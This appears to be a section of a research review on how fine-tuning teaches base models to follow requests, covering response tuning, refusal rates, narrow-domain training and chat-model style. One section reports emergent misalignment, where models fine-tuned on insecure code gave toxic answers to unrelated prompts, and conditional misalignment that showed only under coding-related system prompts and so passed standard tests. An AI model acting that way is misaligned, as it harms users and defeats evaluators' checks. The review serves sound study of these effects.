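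| Gemma-2-9B, Dolly | 65% | 93% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, LIMA | 72% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 62% | 91% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 71% | 92% | 22% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIMA | 85% | 77% | 29% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, Alpaca | 49% | 89% | 12% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, Dolly | 39% | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, LIMA | 41% | 69% | 4% | 9% |

In An and colleagues' results, response-tuned models usually refuse much less often than instruction-tuned models. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, response-tuned models refuse 64% of the time on average and instruction-tuned models 86%. Response tuning comes within 10 points of instruction tuning, or beats it, in three combinations and falls short by 21 to 48 points in the other six. In those six, more unpaired refusals didn't make up for the missing requests, since models trained on 500 refusals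 alone refused less often than models trained on 100 refusals paired with their requests. An and colleagues conclude that response-tuned models need more data but reach refusal rates "approaching" those of instruction-tuned models. This fairly describes Gemma-2-9B with LIMA, the combination they discuss in the main text, but not most of the others.

Response tuning does better in only one combination, Llama-3.1-8B with LIMA. There the response-tuned model refuses 85% of unsafe requests against 77%, but it also refuses 29% of harmless ones against 13%, so part of its lead may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Across all nine combinations, false refusals average about 19% for both methods, which supports An and colleagues' finding that the methods don't differ substantially in false refusals.

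Response-tuned models seem better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones than at refusing the unsafe ones consistently. On XSTest, where the unsafe and harmless requests resemble each other, every response-tuned model in the table refused unsafe requests more often than harmless ones, by at least 37 percentage points. Even Mistral with LIMA, among the weakest at refusing, turned down 41% of the unsafe requests and 4% of the harmless ones, so it can tell many of them apart but often complies anyway. Leaving out instruction-response pairs therefore seems to affect how reliably a model refuses unsafe requests more than whether it can recognise them.

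Response-tuned versions of these models already turned down between 18% and 43% of unsafe requests without any of the 500 added refusals. The responses in the original datasets may partly explain this. LIMA includes 13 prompts that Zhou and colleagues answered with a full or partial refusal, so its version with no added refusals still contains some. A dozen examples can have an effect in a dataset this small. Zhou and colleagues report that as few as six examples could determine whether their model was able to write text with a complex structure.

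The rates also fluctuate. Mistral response-tuned on LIMA refused 60% of unsafe requests with 100 added refusals, 45% with 200 and 41% with 500. Adding refusals should not make a model refuse less, so a difference of a few points between two rates in the table means little. The gaps of 20 points or more are harder to attribute to noise because they recur across models and datasets.

An and colleagues also trained OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining. On AdvBench, one of the four sets of unsafe requests, it refused 68% of requests after response tuning and 97% after instruction tuning. This model too refused less often after response tuning, but its ability to recognise unsafe requests does not seem to depend on hidden instruction data.

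### Whether larger models close the gap

An and colleagues argue that response tuning comes closer to instruction tuning when the base model is larger and has had more pretraining. Their main comparison is between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. With the larger model, the average win rate of response tuning over the three datasets rises from 37.6% to 40.0%, and the share of acceptable answers rises from 84% to 90%. The gap between response tuning and instruction tuning on InFoBench falls from 8 points to 5.

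The rise in acceptable answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because instruction tuning also improves on the larger model, from about 90% acceptable answers to 97%. The gap between the two methods is 6 or 7 points at both sizes.

Response tuning can lead to fewer refusals of unsafe requests than instruction tuning, but the gap varies by model and dataset. With 500 refusals added to Alpaca responses, Gemma-2-2B refuses 45% of unsafe requests after response tuning and 90% after instruction tuning, while the gap for the 9B model is 4 points. The gap also shrinks from the 2B to the 9B model with LIMA, where the response-tuned 2B model refuses less than a third of unsafe requests and the instruction-tuned one refuses 69%. With Dolly, it grows from 10 points to 28. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 are close to Gemma-2-9B in size but have large gaps with Alpaca, so parameter count can't be the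 whole explanation. The two Gemma models also differ in the amount of pretraining text, 2 trillion tokens for the 2B and 8 trillion for the 9B, so comparing them can't separate the effect of model size from that of pretraining.

### An earlier result on closed tasks

Before response tuning, there was evidence that models make little use of the instructions in their training data. Kung and Peng (2023) trained a model with 770 million parameters on several hundred language tasks and tested it on 119 others in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*. Their prompts combined a task definition with worked examples.

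In one experiment, researchers removed nearly all meaning from the task definitions. For classification tasks, they kept only the permitted answers. For example, the definition of a task that shows two possible middles for a short story and asks which makes the story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most tasks that require free text, they removed the definition altogether. In another experiment, they kept the definitions but trained with misleading examples, whose answers had the right form but were wrong.

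Neither change lowered scores much. Models trained with stripped definitions scored almost as well as models trained with full ones. Training on misleading examples worked about as well as training on correct ones with at most 50 training instances per task, and slightly worse with 200. The same held for LLaMA-7B, a larger and newer model. It gave exactly the right answer on 59.2% of classification items with full definitions and 56.6% with stripped ones, compared with 4.4% before training.

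Kung and Peng trace much of the improvement to the form of the answers. With just one training instance per task, the share of classification outputs that were permitted answers rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. Guessing at random among the permitted answers gives 42.6%, so the model had learned little beyond which answers were permitted. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, which shows that the model did eventually learn more than the permitted answers.

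This earlier result resembles the response-tuning result in that the form of the output accounts for most of the gain in both. But guessing works on a classification task only because the task has a short list of permitted answers. A request for a tiramisu recipe has no such list, so guessing can't explain the win rates of response-tuned models.

The free-text tasks in Kung and Peng's experiments seem closer to ordinary requests, but their worked examples still showed the model what the task was. Kung and Peng also tested these models with the same stripped definitions used in training, so the models never had to follow a full instruction unlike their training data. Response-tuned models must follow such instructions at test time, without any examples.

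Kung and Peng limit their claim to models that generalise to new tasks of this kind, and distinguish these from assistants such as Alpaca, which are trained on varied user requests. Their test of Alpaca supports the distinction. When they removed the definitions from its test prompts, its score fell by 3.4 points on classification tasks and by 9.6 on free-text tasks, where there was no short list of answers to choose from.

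Good results on closed tasks don't show that a model follows instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) cites tests that took knowledge and multiple-choice questions and added simple instructions for modifying the answer. Instruction-tuned models could fail to follow these instructions. Kung and Peng suggest that models may learn superficial patterns from instruction tuning rather than learn to follow instructions. They acknowledge that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility they did not study.

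## Training on one narrow domain

Response tuning removes the instructions but keeps a broad range of good answers. Its success suggests that a base model mainly needs to see what good answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning on input-output pairs from one narrow kind of task, with outputs such as poems or chess games that would be wrong answers to nearly every request. They call this single-task finetuning, referred to here as single-domain fine-tuning.

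Single-domain training uses the same chat template and training objective as instruction tuning. The model still learns p(y | x), but every input x and output y comes from one domain. Hewitt and colleagues thought that such training might make a model show the trained behaviour for any input, so that a poetry model would answer a request for a tiramisu recipe with a poem. Or it might break the model, making its output unpredictable and poor. The remaining possibility is that the poetry model writes a recipe. Training on poems does not reward this, because a model that wrote poems for every input could still reach the lowest possible loss.

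### Five narrow datasets

| Dataset | Examples | A typical input | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python (MBPP) | 374 | a request for a function that finds the longest chain in a set of pairs | a short Python program |
| Maths (GSM) | 1,000 | Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? | a few sentences of working and the answer, 72 |
| Poetry | 571 | "Write a poem called The Phoenix and the Turtle" | Shakespeare's poem |
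| Recipes | 1,000 | "Recipe for Miso-Butter Roast Chicken With Acorn Squash Panzanella" | a list of ingredients, then the method |
| Chess | 1,000 | the ratings of two players, 1639 and 1403 | the moves of a game, from "1. e4 e6" to the result "1-0" |

Each dataset has distinctive features. The maths answers repeat every calculation inside double angle brackets, as in "<<48/2=24>>24", and give the final answer after four hash signs. Every recipe begins with a hyphen because the list of ingredients comes first. The poems are famous enough that a base model may already have memorised some of them.

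Hewitt and colleagues used the same two base models and training settings as for response tuning. The smaller datasets give fewer updates per pass, so the Python models had only about 30 to 120 updates in total.

They also chose the number of passes as before, by how well a model answered general requests. A developer who wanted a maths model would choose by maths accuracy instead, and might well train for longer. The results therefore describe narrow training that stops at a good point for general requests. These results don't include the models' scores on the narrow tasks, so we can't tell how thoroughly each model had learned its domain by then.

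### Win rates after narrow training

The opponent is again the same base model after instruction tuning on LIMA. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% ± 0.14 | 4.7% ± 0.57 |
| Python | 16.9% ± 0.70 | 10.4% ± 1.0 |
| Maths | 23.7% ± 0.74 | 30.3% ± 0.6 |
| Poetry | 22.9% ± 0.97 | 21.9% ± 0.48 |
| Recipes | 14.6% ± 0.81 | 21.5% ± 0.86 |
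| Chess | 2.1% ± 0.36 | 6.3% ± 1.1 |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for the poetry-tuned Llama-2-7B, but in the table of results that is the figure for maths.)

Four of the five datasets raise the win rate well above the base model's. Maths helps most, adding 21 points for Llama-2-7B (about half of what response tuning adds) and 26 for OLMo (about two thirds). The lowest win rate among these four datasets is 10.4%, for OLMo trained on Python. Hewitt and colleagues usually find responses reasonable above roughly that level.

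The order of the datasets depends on the base model. Python scores about 2 points higher than recipes on Llama-2-7B but 11 points lower on OLMo, so the table doesn't give a general ranking of domains. Maths may do best because its answers are ordinary English sentences that lead to a conclusion and then end, but no experiment tested this.

None of the models trained on narrow datasets comes close to response tuning's 43% win rate, even though those datasets include inputs and response tuning uses none. Training on a broad set of answers seems to help more than training on a narrow set of input-answer pairs. Part of the difference may be due to style, since the response-tuned models learned from the same LIMA answers as their opponent and the judge could be comparing similarly written responses.

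The outputs show how far these models are from good assistants. Hewitt and colleagues print each Llama-2-7B model's answer to the question of how US states got their names. The poetry-tuned model writes plain prose about geographical features and early settlers. The Python-tuned model goes through the states one by one, with no code. The maths-tuned model sorts the names into groups, but it lists Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes and derives Kentucky from a "Col. James Kent". The recipe-tuned model starts with a hyphen and an unrelated person's name and Twitter handle, then lists states with their origins. These four models follow the instruction in the weak sense that they answer the question, while the fifth replies with a chess game.

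### Where the trained style appears

If a maths-tuned model answers a question about state names in prose, its maths style must depend on the request. Hewitt and colleagues examined this by measuring how closely each request and each response resembled the maths data. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists u and v:

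$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

For every instruction in LIMA, they computed its similarity to the maths problems. They then gave the instruction to the maths-tuned model and scored its response r by

$$d(r) = s(r, R_{\text{GSM}}) - s(r, R_{\text{LIMA}})$$

where s is the similarity of the response to a dataset's responses. A high score means that the response looks more like a maths solution than like a general answer. Subtracting the LIMA term matters because any two pieces of fluent English have something in common.

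When a request closely resembles the maths problems, the model answers in the dataset's style, including its special notation. Its answers to most other requests are ordinary, except that they end with four hash signs and a whole number, such as "####1", as every maths solution in the dataset does.

The double angle brackets around sums are better evidence than the plot, because an instruction-tuned model would not be expected to produce them. The plot covers only the maths-tuned model, and the two similarities would probably rise together for an instruction-tuned model as well, since any competent model gives a maths-like answer to a maths question. The analysis is also qualitative and limited to one of the five domains, so it gives no threshold of similarity at which the trained style takes over.

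### Why chess is different

After training on chess games, the models respond to nearly every request with a chess game. Llama-2-7B's win rate stays at the level of the base model, and OLMo's rises only from 4.7% to 6.3%, compared with gains of about 6 to 26 points from the other datasets. Since training on a narrow domain can make the trained behaviour appear everywhere, the general answers after training on the other four datasets were not guaranteed.

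Hewitt and colleagues speculate that the cause is partly the very low entropy of the way chess games begin. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of outcome i, and the result is in bits. If half of all games opened with one move, a quarter with another, and an eighth with each of two more, the entropy of the first move would be 1.75 bits. A choice among 1,024 equally likely opening phrases would have an entropy of 10 bits.

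Low entropy could matter because every chess output starts with "1." and usually one of a few moves, so training can push the probability of those tokens close to 1 regardless of the input. Greedy decoding then selects them for any request. After "1. e4", even a base model would naturally continue with the rest of a game.

The recipes show that a predictable first token is not enough to prevent an answer. All of them begin with a hyphen, and so does the recipe-tuned model's answer about the states. But a hyphen can introduce a list of anything, a freedom that a chess opening does not leave. If the explanation is right, the effect depends on how long the output remains predictable and whether an answer could still follow.

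Other differences between chess and the other domains might explain the result equally well. The two players' ratings are little help in predicting their moves, so a model can ignore them and predict almost as well, whereas a model that ignored a poem's title would predict the poem much worse. The chess input is also not a request, and the output is hardly English. Hewitt and colleagues ran no experiment to separate these possibilities, though training on games that start from varied positions would be one way to do so.

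### What the narrow data lack

The narrow datasets do contain instructions and responses. The poetry dataset pairs requests such as "Write a poem called The Phoenix and the Turtle" with poems, the Python dataset pairs requests with programs that fulfil them, and the maths dataset pairs questions with answers. Hewitt and colleagues call the result instruction following without instruction tuning because their definition of instruction tuning requires a broad range of requests, which these datasets lack.

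The poetry experiment can establish only so much, because its dataset still teaches the model that its output should depend on the user's request, at least on the title, and the model might extend that lesson to other requests. Response tuning is cleaner evidence that a base model can learn to follow instructions without examples that pair them with responses. Single-domain fine-tuning also shows that a model can roughly follow instructions without training on a wide range of requests or on suitable answers to them.

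What the model learns about requests doesn't seem to drive the win rates, though. If it did, we would expect the datasets with the clearest instructions to do best. Python inputs are plain commands and recipe inputs are only titles, yet OLMo wins about twice as often when trained on the recipes. Hewitt and colleagues don't report training on the maths solutions or poems without their inputs, which would show how much pairing inputs with responses contributes.

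The maths dataset and LIMA each have about 1,000 examples, but the judge favours the LIMA-tuned model roughly 70% to 76% of the time. This gives a rough idea of the benefit of broader training data. Some of the advantage comes from LIMA's answers being closer to what a user wants, and studies of instruction diversity separate these two effects better.

### When one output format takes over

Before these experiments, researchers had mostly found that training on one task made models worse at others. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5 XXL, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The only outputs in the training data were "True" and "False". They then prompted the model to do other tasks, giving it one worked example of each.

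After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were also "True" or "False". When asked to summarise a report of Lewis Hamilton's win at the Italian Grand Prix, the tuned model wrote "True". Its score on the trivia questions fell from 17.6% to 0.15%. Accuracy rose from 46% to 73% on a different test that also required one of a few labels, so the training had not harmed the model on every task.

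Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation and found that it happens at the very start of training, before the model learns when to write "True" and when to write "False". To isolate the format, they shuffled the labels so that they were unrelated to the sentences. At the first step, training on real and on shuffled labels pushed the model's parameters in nearly the same direction (a cosine close to 1). After 400 steps, the cosine was only about 0.2.

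Their remedy indicates that the other abilities were still there. They first trained a small set of extra input vectors, which absorbed most of the format, and only then trained the model itself with those vectors attached. With the vectors removed, the model again scored 17.6% on the trivia questions and was slightly better than the ordinary fine-tuned model at the trained task. Similarly, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes format specialisation as a rapid, early form of forgetting that may leave a model's deeper knowledge intact.

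Training on a narrow domain does less damage to other tasks when the output format is wider. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) trained checkpoints of the small model OLMo-1B on classification tasks, and scores on tasks such as summarising fell by 61.4% on average. Training on tasks that require free text did not change classification scores, but the base models classified at chance level and so had no classification ability to lose. Sun and Dredze also found that tuned models did about as well when a readable instruction replaced the prompt format used in training. They take this to agree with the finding that models still follow instructions after tuning without them, although their instructions covered a handful of standard language tasks and came with four worked examples.

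Chess fits this pattern because its output, though longer than "True", is very predictable at the start. Poems, programs and maths solutions vary far more. However, variety in the wording can't fully explain the results. Wang and colleagues also trained mT5 to translate English into French, where the sentences vary without limit, and its trivia score with four worked examples in the prompt still fell from 19.0% to 3.2%. All the outputs were in French, which is itself a narrow format. The model, prompts and length of training also differ from those of Hewitt and colleagues, so the comparison supports the low-entropy explanation but doesn't prove it.

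### Maths training and stated requirements

Despite the gains from maths training, later work on reasoning models suggests that it can make a model worse at giving answers that meet stated requirements. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on maths. For two versions they used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model, one with long reasoning and one without. For a third they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded when the final answer is correct.

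The table shows accuracy on competition-style maths problems (MATH500) and on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check.

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 69.2 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 85.0 | 42.3 |
| Solutions without long reasoning | 77.2 | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 70.0 |

Supervised training on maths lowered the model's IFEval score by more than a third, while reinforcement learning on the same problems didn't lower it at all. The narrowness of the domain therefore can't explain the loss on its own. Huan and colleagues attribute it to how far each method moves the model from where it started, since supervised training changed the probabilities of its output tokens much more. Their measure of change in the model's internal states fits this explanation less well. On tasks that don't need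 reasoning, the average shift was nearly equal after training on long reasoning (38.2) and after reinforcement learning (36.9), although the IFEval scores are 28 points apart.

These results don't contradict the win rates for maths-tuned Llama-2-7B, because the models had different starting points. Llama-2-7B hardly answered requests before tuning, so training could hardly make it worse. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 69.2 on IFEval before any fine-tuning. Perhaps its pretraining included instruction data. The score may also be high because a program that checks whether text contains no commas or includes a required word can pass text that a person would not accept as an answer. Narrow training can evidently give a weak model a rough ability to answer requests but make a stronger one less precise.

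A second study, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested instruction following inside the trained domain. It attached one to three conditions, such as a word limit, a language or an exact closing phrase, to each of 420 maths problems. Its stricter score counts a response only if it meets every condition. After supervised training on about 18,000 long maths solutions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 15.95% to 7.86%, while its average maths accuracy rose from 13.6% to 23.1%. Reinforcement learning also lowered the score, to 10.48%, so it did not protect instruction following here as it had in the IFEval test.

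The one clear exception among the smaller models was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rose from 10.00% to 10.95%, a difference of four problems, when the reward included a small bonus for marking off its reasoning with tags.

Long reasoning may cause some of the harm attributed to training on maths. Fu and colleagues found that compliance with instructions falls as the reasoning gets longer, and suggest that this is because the conditions end up too far from the final answer. When they repeated the conditions after the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's compliance score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, though it solved fewer of the problems. The solutions in Hewitt and colleagues' single-domain experiment were only a few sentences long, so this difficulty did not arise.

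### Harmful behaviour from narrow data

A trace such as "####1" is harmless, but fine-tuning can also spread a harmful tendency to unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on assistant responses containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, and some of them also gave toxic or otherwise troubling responses to general prompts. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. The domain was programming in every case, so the content of the examples must have made the difference.

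The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which already followed instructions before the narrow training. These results therefore show a change in how a model answers, but not whether training on insecure code would teach a base model to answer in the first place. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes somewhat closer to that question by testing a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Fine-tuning on incorrect data made this version about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary one, so the effect doesn't require learned refusals. But the version without safety training had been rewarded in training for answering every query, so it was still far from a base model.

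In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found misalignment from narrow training consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was more common in larger models and appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Format specialisation in mT5 began in the first steps, so the two effects probably arise in different ways. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early to avoid misalignment, but this would not prevent a model from answering everything with "True".

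Similarity to the training data also matters here. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activations for training prompts and test prompts. When the two sets overlapped more, narrow fine-tuning shifted them in more similar ways. This parallels, inside the model, the finding that maths-like requests get maths-style answers, but it is a correlation and doesn't explain why some tendencies spread further than others. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing accounts rest on different combinations of data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

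### Testing a narrowly tuned model

Hewitt and colleagues warn that a base model fine-tuned only to write recipes may well behave as a general chatbot on inputs unlike its training data. They therefore advise developers to put such a model through the same tests and safety trials as a general-purpose chatbot, rather than testing only its recipes. This testing is especially important because a set of recipes or maths solutions contains no examples of refusing a dangerous request. Developers also cannot rely on fine-tuning to confine a model to its task, because, as Hewitt and colleagues remark in their plain-language account, it is surprisingly hard to change a model's behaviour in general.

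General tests can miss problems that appear only when a prompt relates to the narrow domain. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions. When a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions, it gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of them. Developers therefore need to test ordinary requests both on their own and in prompts that resemble the training data.

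## Training on text that answers no question

Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, trained base models to continue web articles from their first halves. The second half of an article fulfils no request, unlike a poem or a maths solution that follows a request in training. The models learned to answer questions, but only when a chat model had written the second halves.

### Articles with a machine-written ending

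Xie and colleagues sampled 80,000 articles from OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages collected through Reddit. They cut each article at a random point in its middle half, gave the first part to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo without any directions, and used the output as the new ending. They then fine-tuned a model with the first part as the instruction and the new ending as the response. They trained for three passes over the data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

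They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the scores below are averages over three runs.

| Author of the second halves | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| The original human writers | 3.82 | 3.57 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.59 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.93 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 5.12 | 7.29 |

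The second row is a control that uses the same corpus, number of examples and training method, and changes only who wrote the endings. Further training on half-articles therefore does not improve the score by itself, so the improvement must come from something in the chat models' text.

When trained on GPT-4-Turbo's endings, Mistral-7B scores higher than its first official chat version, which scores 6.84. Llama-2-7B stays well below its own chat version, which scores 6.27. The two columns aren't directly comparable because Xie and colleagues used a different prompt template for each model at test time. Untuned models seem especially sensitive to the template. Before tuning, Llama-3-70B scored only 2.71, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 5.5.

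The outputs show that training changes more than the model's style, because the model starts answering questions instead of continuing them. One test question is about the cause of a server error. The untuned Llama-3-8B continues it as a forum post by someone with the same problem, then repeats a sentence until it reaches the length limit. After training on GPT-4-Turbo's endings, the model lists possible causes and steps for finding the right one.

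The chat model doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. Llama-2-7B-chat has the same base model as the model trained on its endings, yet those endings produced more than half the gain that GPT-4-Turbo's did. The effect doesn't need 80,000 examples either. With 1,000, Mistral-7B scored 6.28 after training on GPT-4-Turbo's endings and 3.83 after training on the original text.

Ordinary instruction data did no better on this test. Mistral-7B scored 6.56 after training on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions with GPT-4 responses, compared with 6.75 after training on 10,000 article endings from GPT-4-Turbo. The two datasets come from different versions of GPT-4, so the small difference in scores is little evidence that either kind of data is better.

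Meeting stated requirements is harder. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B scored 36% after training on 300,000 article endings, and Meta's official chat version scored 76%. But a version trained on 300,000 ordinary instruction examples scored only 39%, so the lack of instructions can't explain most of the gap.

Since GPT-4 is the judge, it might give higher scores to models that imitate it. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 10,000 endings from each of three Claude 3 models, and Mistral-7B scored between 6.45 and 6.87. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a preference for GPT-4's own style. GPT-4 might still prefer the way chat models write in general, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that expert evaluation is needed to tell real improvement from imitated style.

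### Looking for hidden instructions

A chat model given half an article and no directions sometimes summarises the text or guesses what the user wants instead of continuing the article. These replies are ordinary assistant answers, and enough of them would turn the dataset into instruction data.

To look for hidden instructions, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each of 2,000 examples could be instruction-tuning data. It flagged 0.7% of the articles with GPT-4-Turbo endings and 99.3% of Alpaca. It also flagged 0.5% of a set of articles that should have contained no instructions, so 0.7% is close to its false-alarm rate. They also checked for dialogue, which was less common in the articles with GPT-4-Turbo endings (8.3%) than in the originals (13.4%). Removing the flagged instructions and dialogue from a set of 1,000 examples lowered Mistral-7B's score only from 6.28 to 6.26.

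The other check relied on capital letters. Most cuts fall in the middle of a sentence, so a true continuation usually starts with a lowercase letter. Xie and colleagues removed endings that started with a capital, unless the original continuation also did. This removed about 7,000 of the 80,000 examples, and Mistral-7B scored 7.31 without them, compared with 7.29 with them.

These checks give different estimates of how many replies there were. The capital-letter rule removed almost 9% of the data, more than ten times the share that GPT-4o flagged. Either the rule removed many harmless endings, or GPT-4o missed many replies, perhaps because its prompt described text that starts with a command. The rule also keeps any reply whose original continuation began with a capital letter. If that was true of one article in ten, several hundred replies could remain, and LIMA's results show that about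 a thousand good answers can be enough to teach instruction following.

The Claude experiment makes hidden replies a less likely explanation. Its system prompt instructed the chat model to continue directly from the end of the given sentence. This should have prevented most replies, yet scores still rose by about 3 points. Training on 1,000 examples that pass both filters would be a stricter test.

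### The style of a chat model

If the endings contain few hidden answers, their style may explain the effect. Chat models keep a recognisable style even when they continue someone else's text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an experiment by Reinhart and colleagues that resembles how these endings were made. Chat models received 500 words of human text and had to write the next 500 in the same style. They used present participial clauses (such as "hoping for rain" in "she waited, hoping for rain") two to five times as often as people, and nouns made from other words, such as "removal", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama base models imitated the human text better than their instruction-tuned versions did.

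Other comparisons give similar results. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds the same two habits in nearly every model and kind of text it examines. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model, Llama 3.1, again came closest to human style overall. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds that text from recent instruction-tuned models is less varied and easier to parse than English news, which suggests it is also more predictable.

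Chat-model endings therefore give 80,000 varied articles a common style that the human endings lack. But extra participles alone can't explain why a model answers a question about a server error. A base model may have learned from assistant text in its pretraining corpus that writers with this style also answer questions, in which case training on the style would make answers more probable too. None of these comparisons tests whether this happens.

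### News in an assistant's tone

An and colleagues applied response tuning to text that wasn't a response to anything, training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news passages. The model averaged 3.24 out of 5 on JustEval, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 for the same model trained on LIMA's responses. Training on news therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that training on LIMA's responses did. When asked how bees make honey, the news-trained model explained it correctly in four short sentences.

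GPT-4o edited the news articles before the model was trained on them, so this result doesn't show that any well-formed text will do. GPT-4o chose an excerpt from each article, removed headings and disclaimers, and improved its readability. Its prompt also asked for a "friendly and conversational assistant style". An and colleagues don't report a run on the original passages, which would have been a control like the human endings that Xie and colleagues used.

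Such rewriting changes style much more than content. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), texts written by people kept close to their original meaning after three chat models polished them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that chat models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives, even when asked for minimal edits to essays.

Friendliness is probably not the important part of the rewriting. The two training passages that An and colleagues print, one about companies' social media rules and one about a sculpture in Edinburgh, contain no greetings or direct address to the reader. Each is a short paragraph that reads like a news summary. It starts with its subject and ends once the subject is covered, much like a brief answer to a question about the news.

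### What rewriting does to real answers

A separate experiment by An and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of style. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite the responses in Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA to make them clearer, better structured and friendlier. They then compared models trained on the rewritten responses with models trained on the originals, using length-controlled win rates. The table shows the results averaged over four base models.

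| Rewritten responses | Authors of the originals | Win rate, response tuning | Win rate, instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-4 | 50% | 54% |
| LIMA | mostly people | 60% | 62% |
| Dolly | people | 67% | 66% |

Rewriting the answers helps most where people wrote all of them and hardly at all where a chat model did. An and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's responses left little room for improvement. The gains are similar with and without instructions, so the benefit of a better style doesn't depend on including the instructions in training.

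Some of the gain may come from more relevant answers rather than from style, because the rewriting model received the user's request along with the original answer. For example, one original LIMA answer about why aircraft dim their cabin lights opens with safety as the reason, while the rewritten version first restates the topic of the question.

A base model can learn to answer without a chat model's style, although that style can raise the judge's scores. Human evaluators accepted 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers after response tuning on Dolly's original, human-written responses. Its JustEval score was 3.39, only slightly above the score for rewritten news.

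### Why poems work and web articles don't

Training on poems and recipes led Llama-2-7B to answer general requests, but training on web articles did not, even though people wrote all of these texts. The difference might come from the paired format, where the output starts, how long it is or how it ends.

*LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) turned existing human-written text into pairs of instructions and responses. For each of 10,000 web passages and 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts, GPT-3 wrote an instruction that the text could answer. A post about dipping pizza rolls in ranch dressing, for example, became the response to "Describe your favorite snack food." A model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on the full dataset wrote better long texts on request than an untuned model with 30 billion. But these passages make up only 54% of the dataset. The rest includes Stack Exchange answers,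 how-to guides and standard language tasks, which could have taught the model to answer even without these passages.

The table sets the failed case beside the successful ones.

| Training output | Author | What comes before it in training | Where it starts | Does the model answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second halves of articles | people | the first half | mid-article | no |
| Second halves of articles | chat model | the first half | mid-article | yes |
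| Rewritten news | people, then GPT-4o | no instruction | at a sentence | yes |
| Dolly responses | people | no instruction | at the beginning | yes |
| Poems and recipes | people | a request or title | at the beginning | roughly |

None of the first three features explains the failure on its own. Human authorship doesn't prevent answering, since Dolly's human-written responses work. The text doesn't need to be paired with a request, since Dolly's responses and the news both work without one. Starting in the middle of an article doesn't prevent answering either, since the chat models' endings usually start there too.

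The remaining differences are length and how the text ends. A poem, a recipe or a Dolly answer is complete and usually fairly short. Chat models probably also bring an article to a close within a few hundred words. The human-written half of a long article may run much longer, and text scraped from the web can end in links or other leftovers. If an article is longer than the training window, the model doesn't see the ending.

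Ending a response cleanly does improve the score. Hewitt and colleagues also adapted Llama-2-7B with three hand-written rules and no training, and its win rate was 24.4%. Without the rule that gradually makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, the win rate fell to 10.4%. This was still well above the base model's 2.4%, so the score depends on more than stopping in time. Training on chess games, which are short and have a definite end, didn't help.

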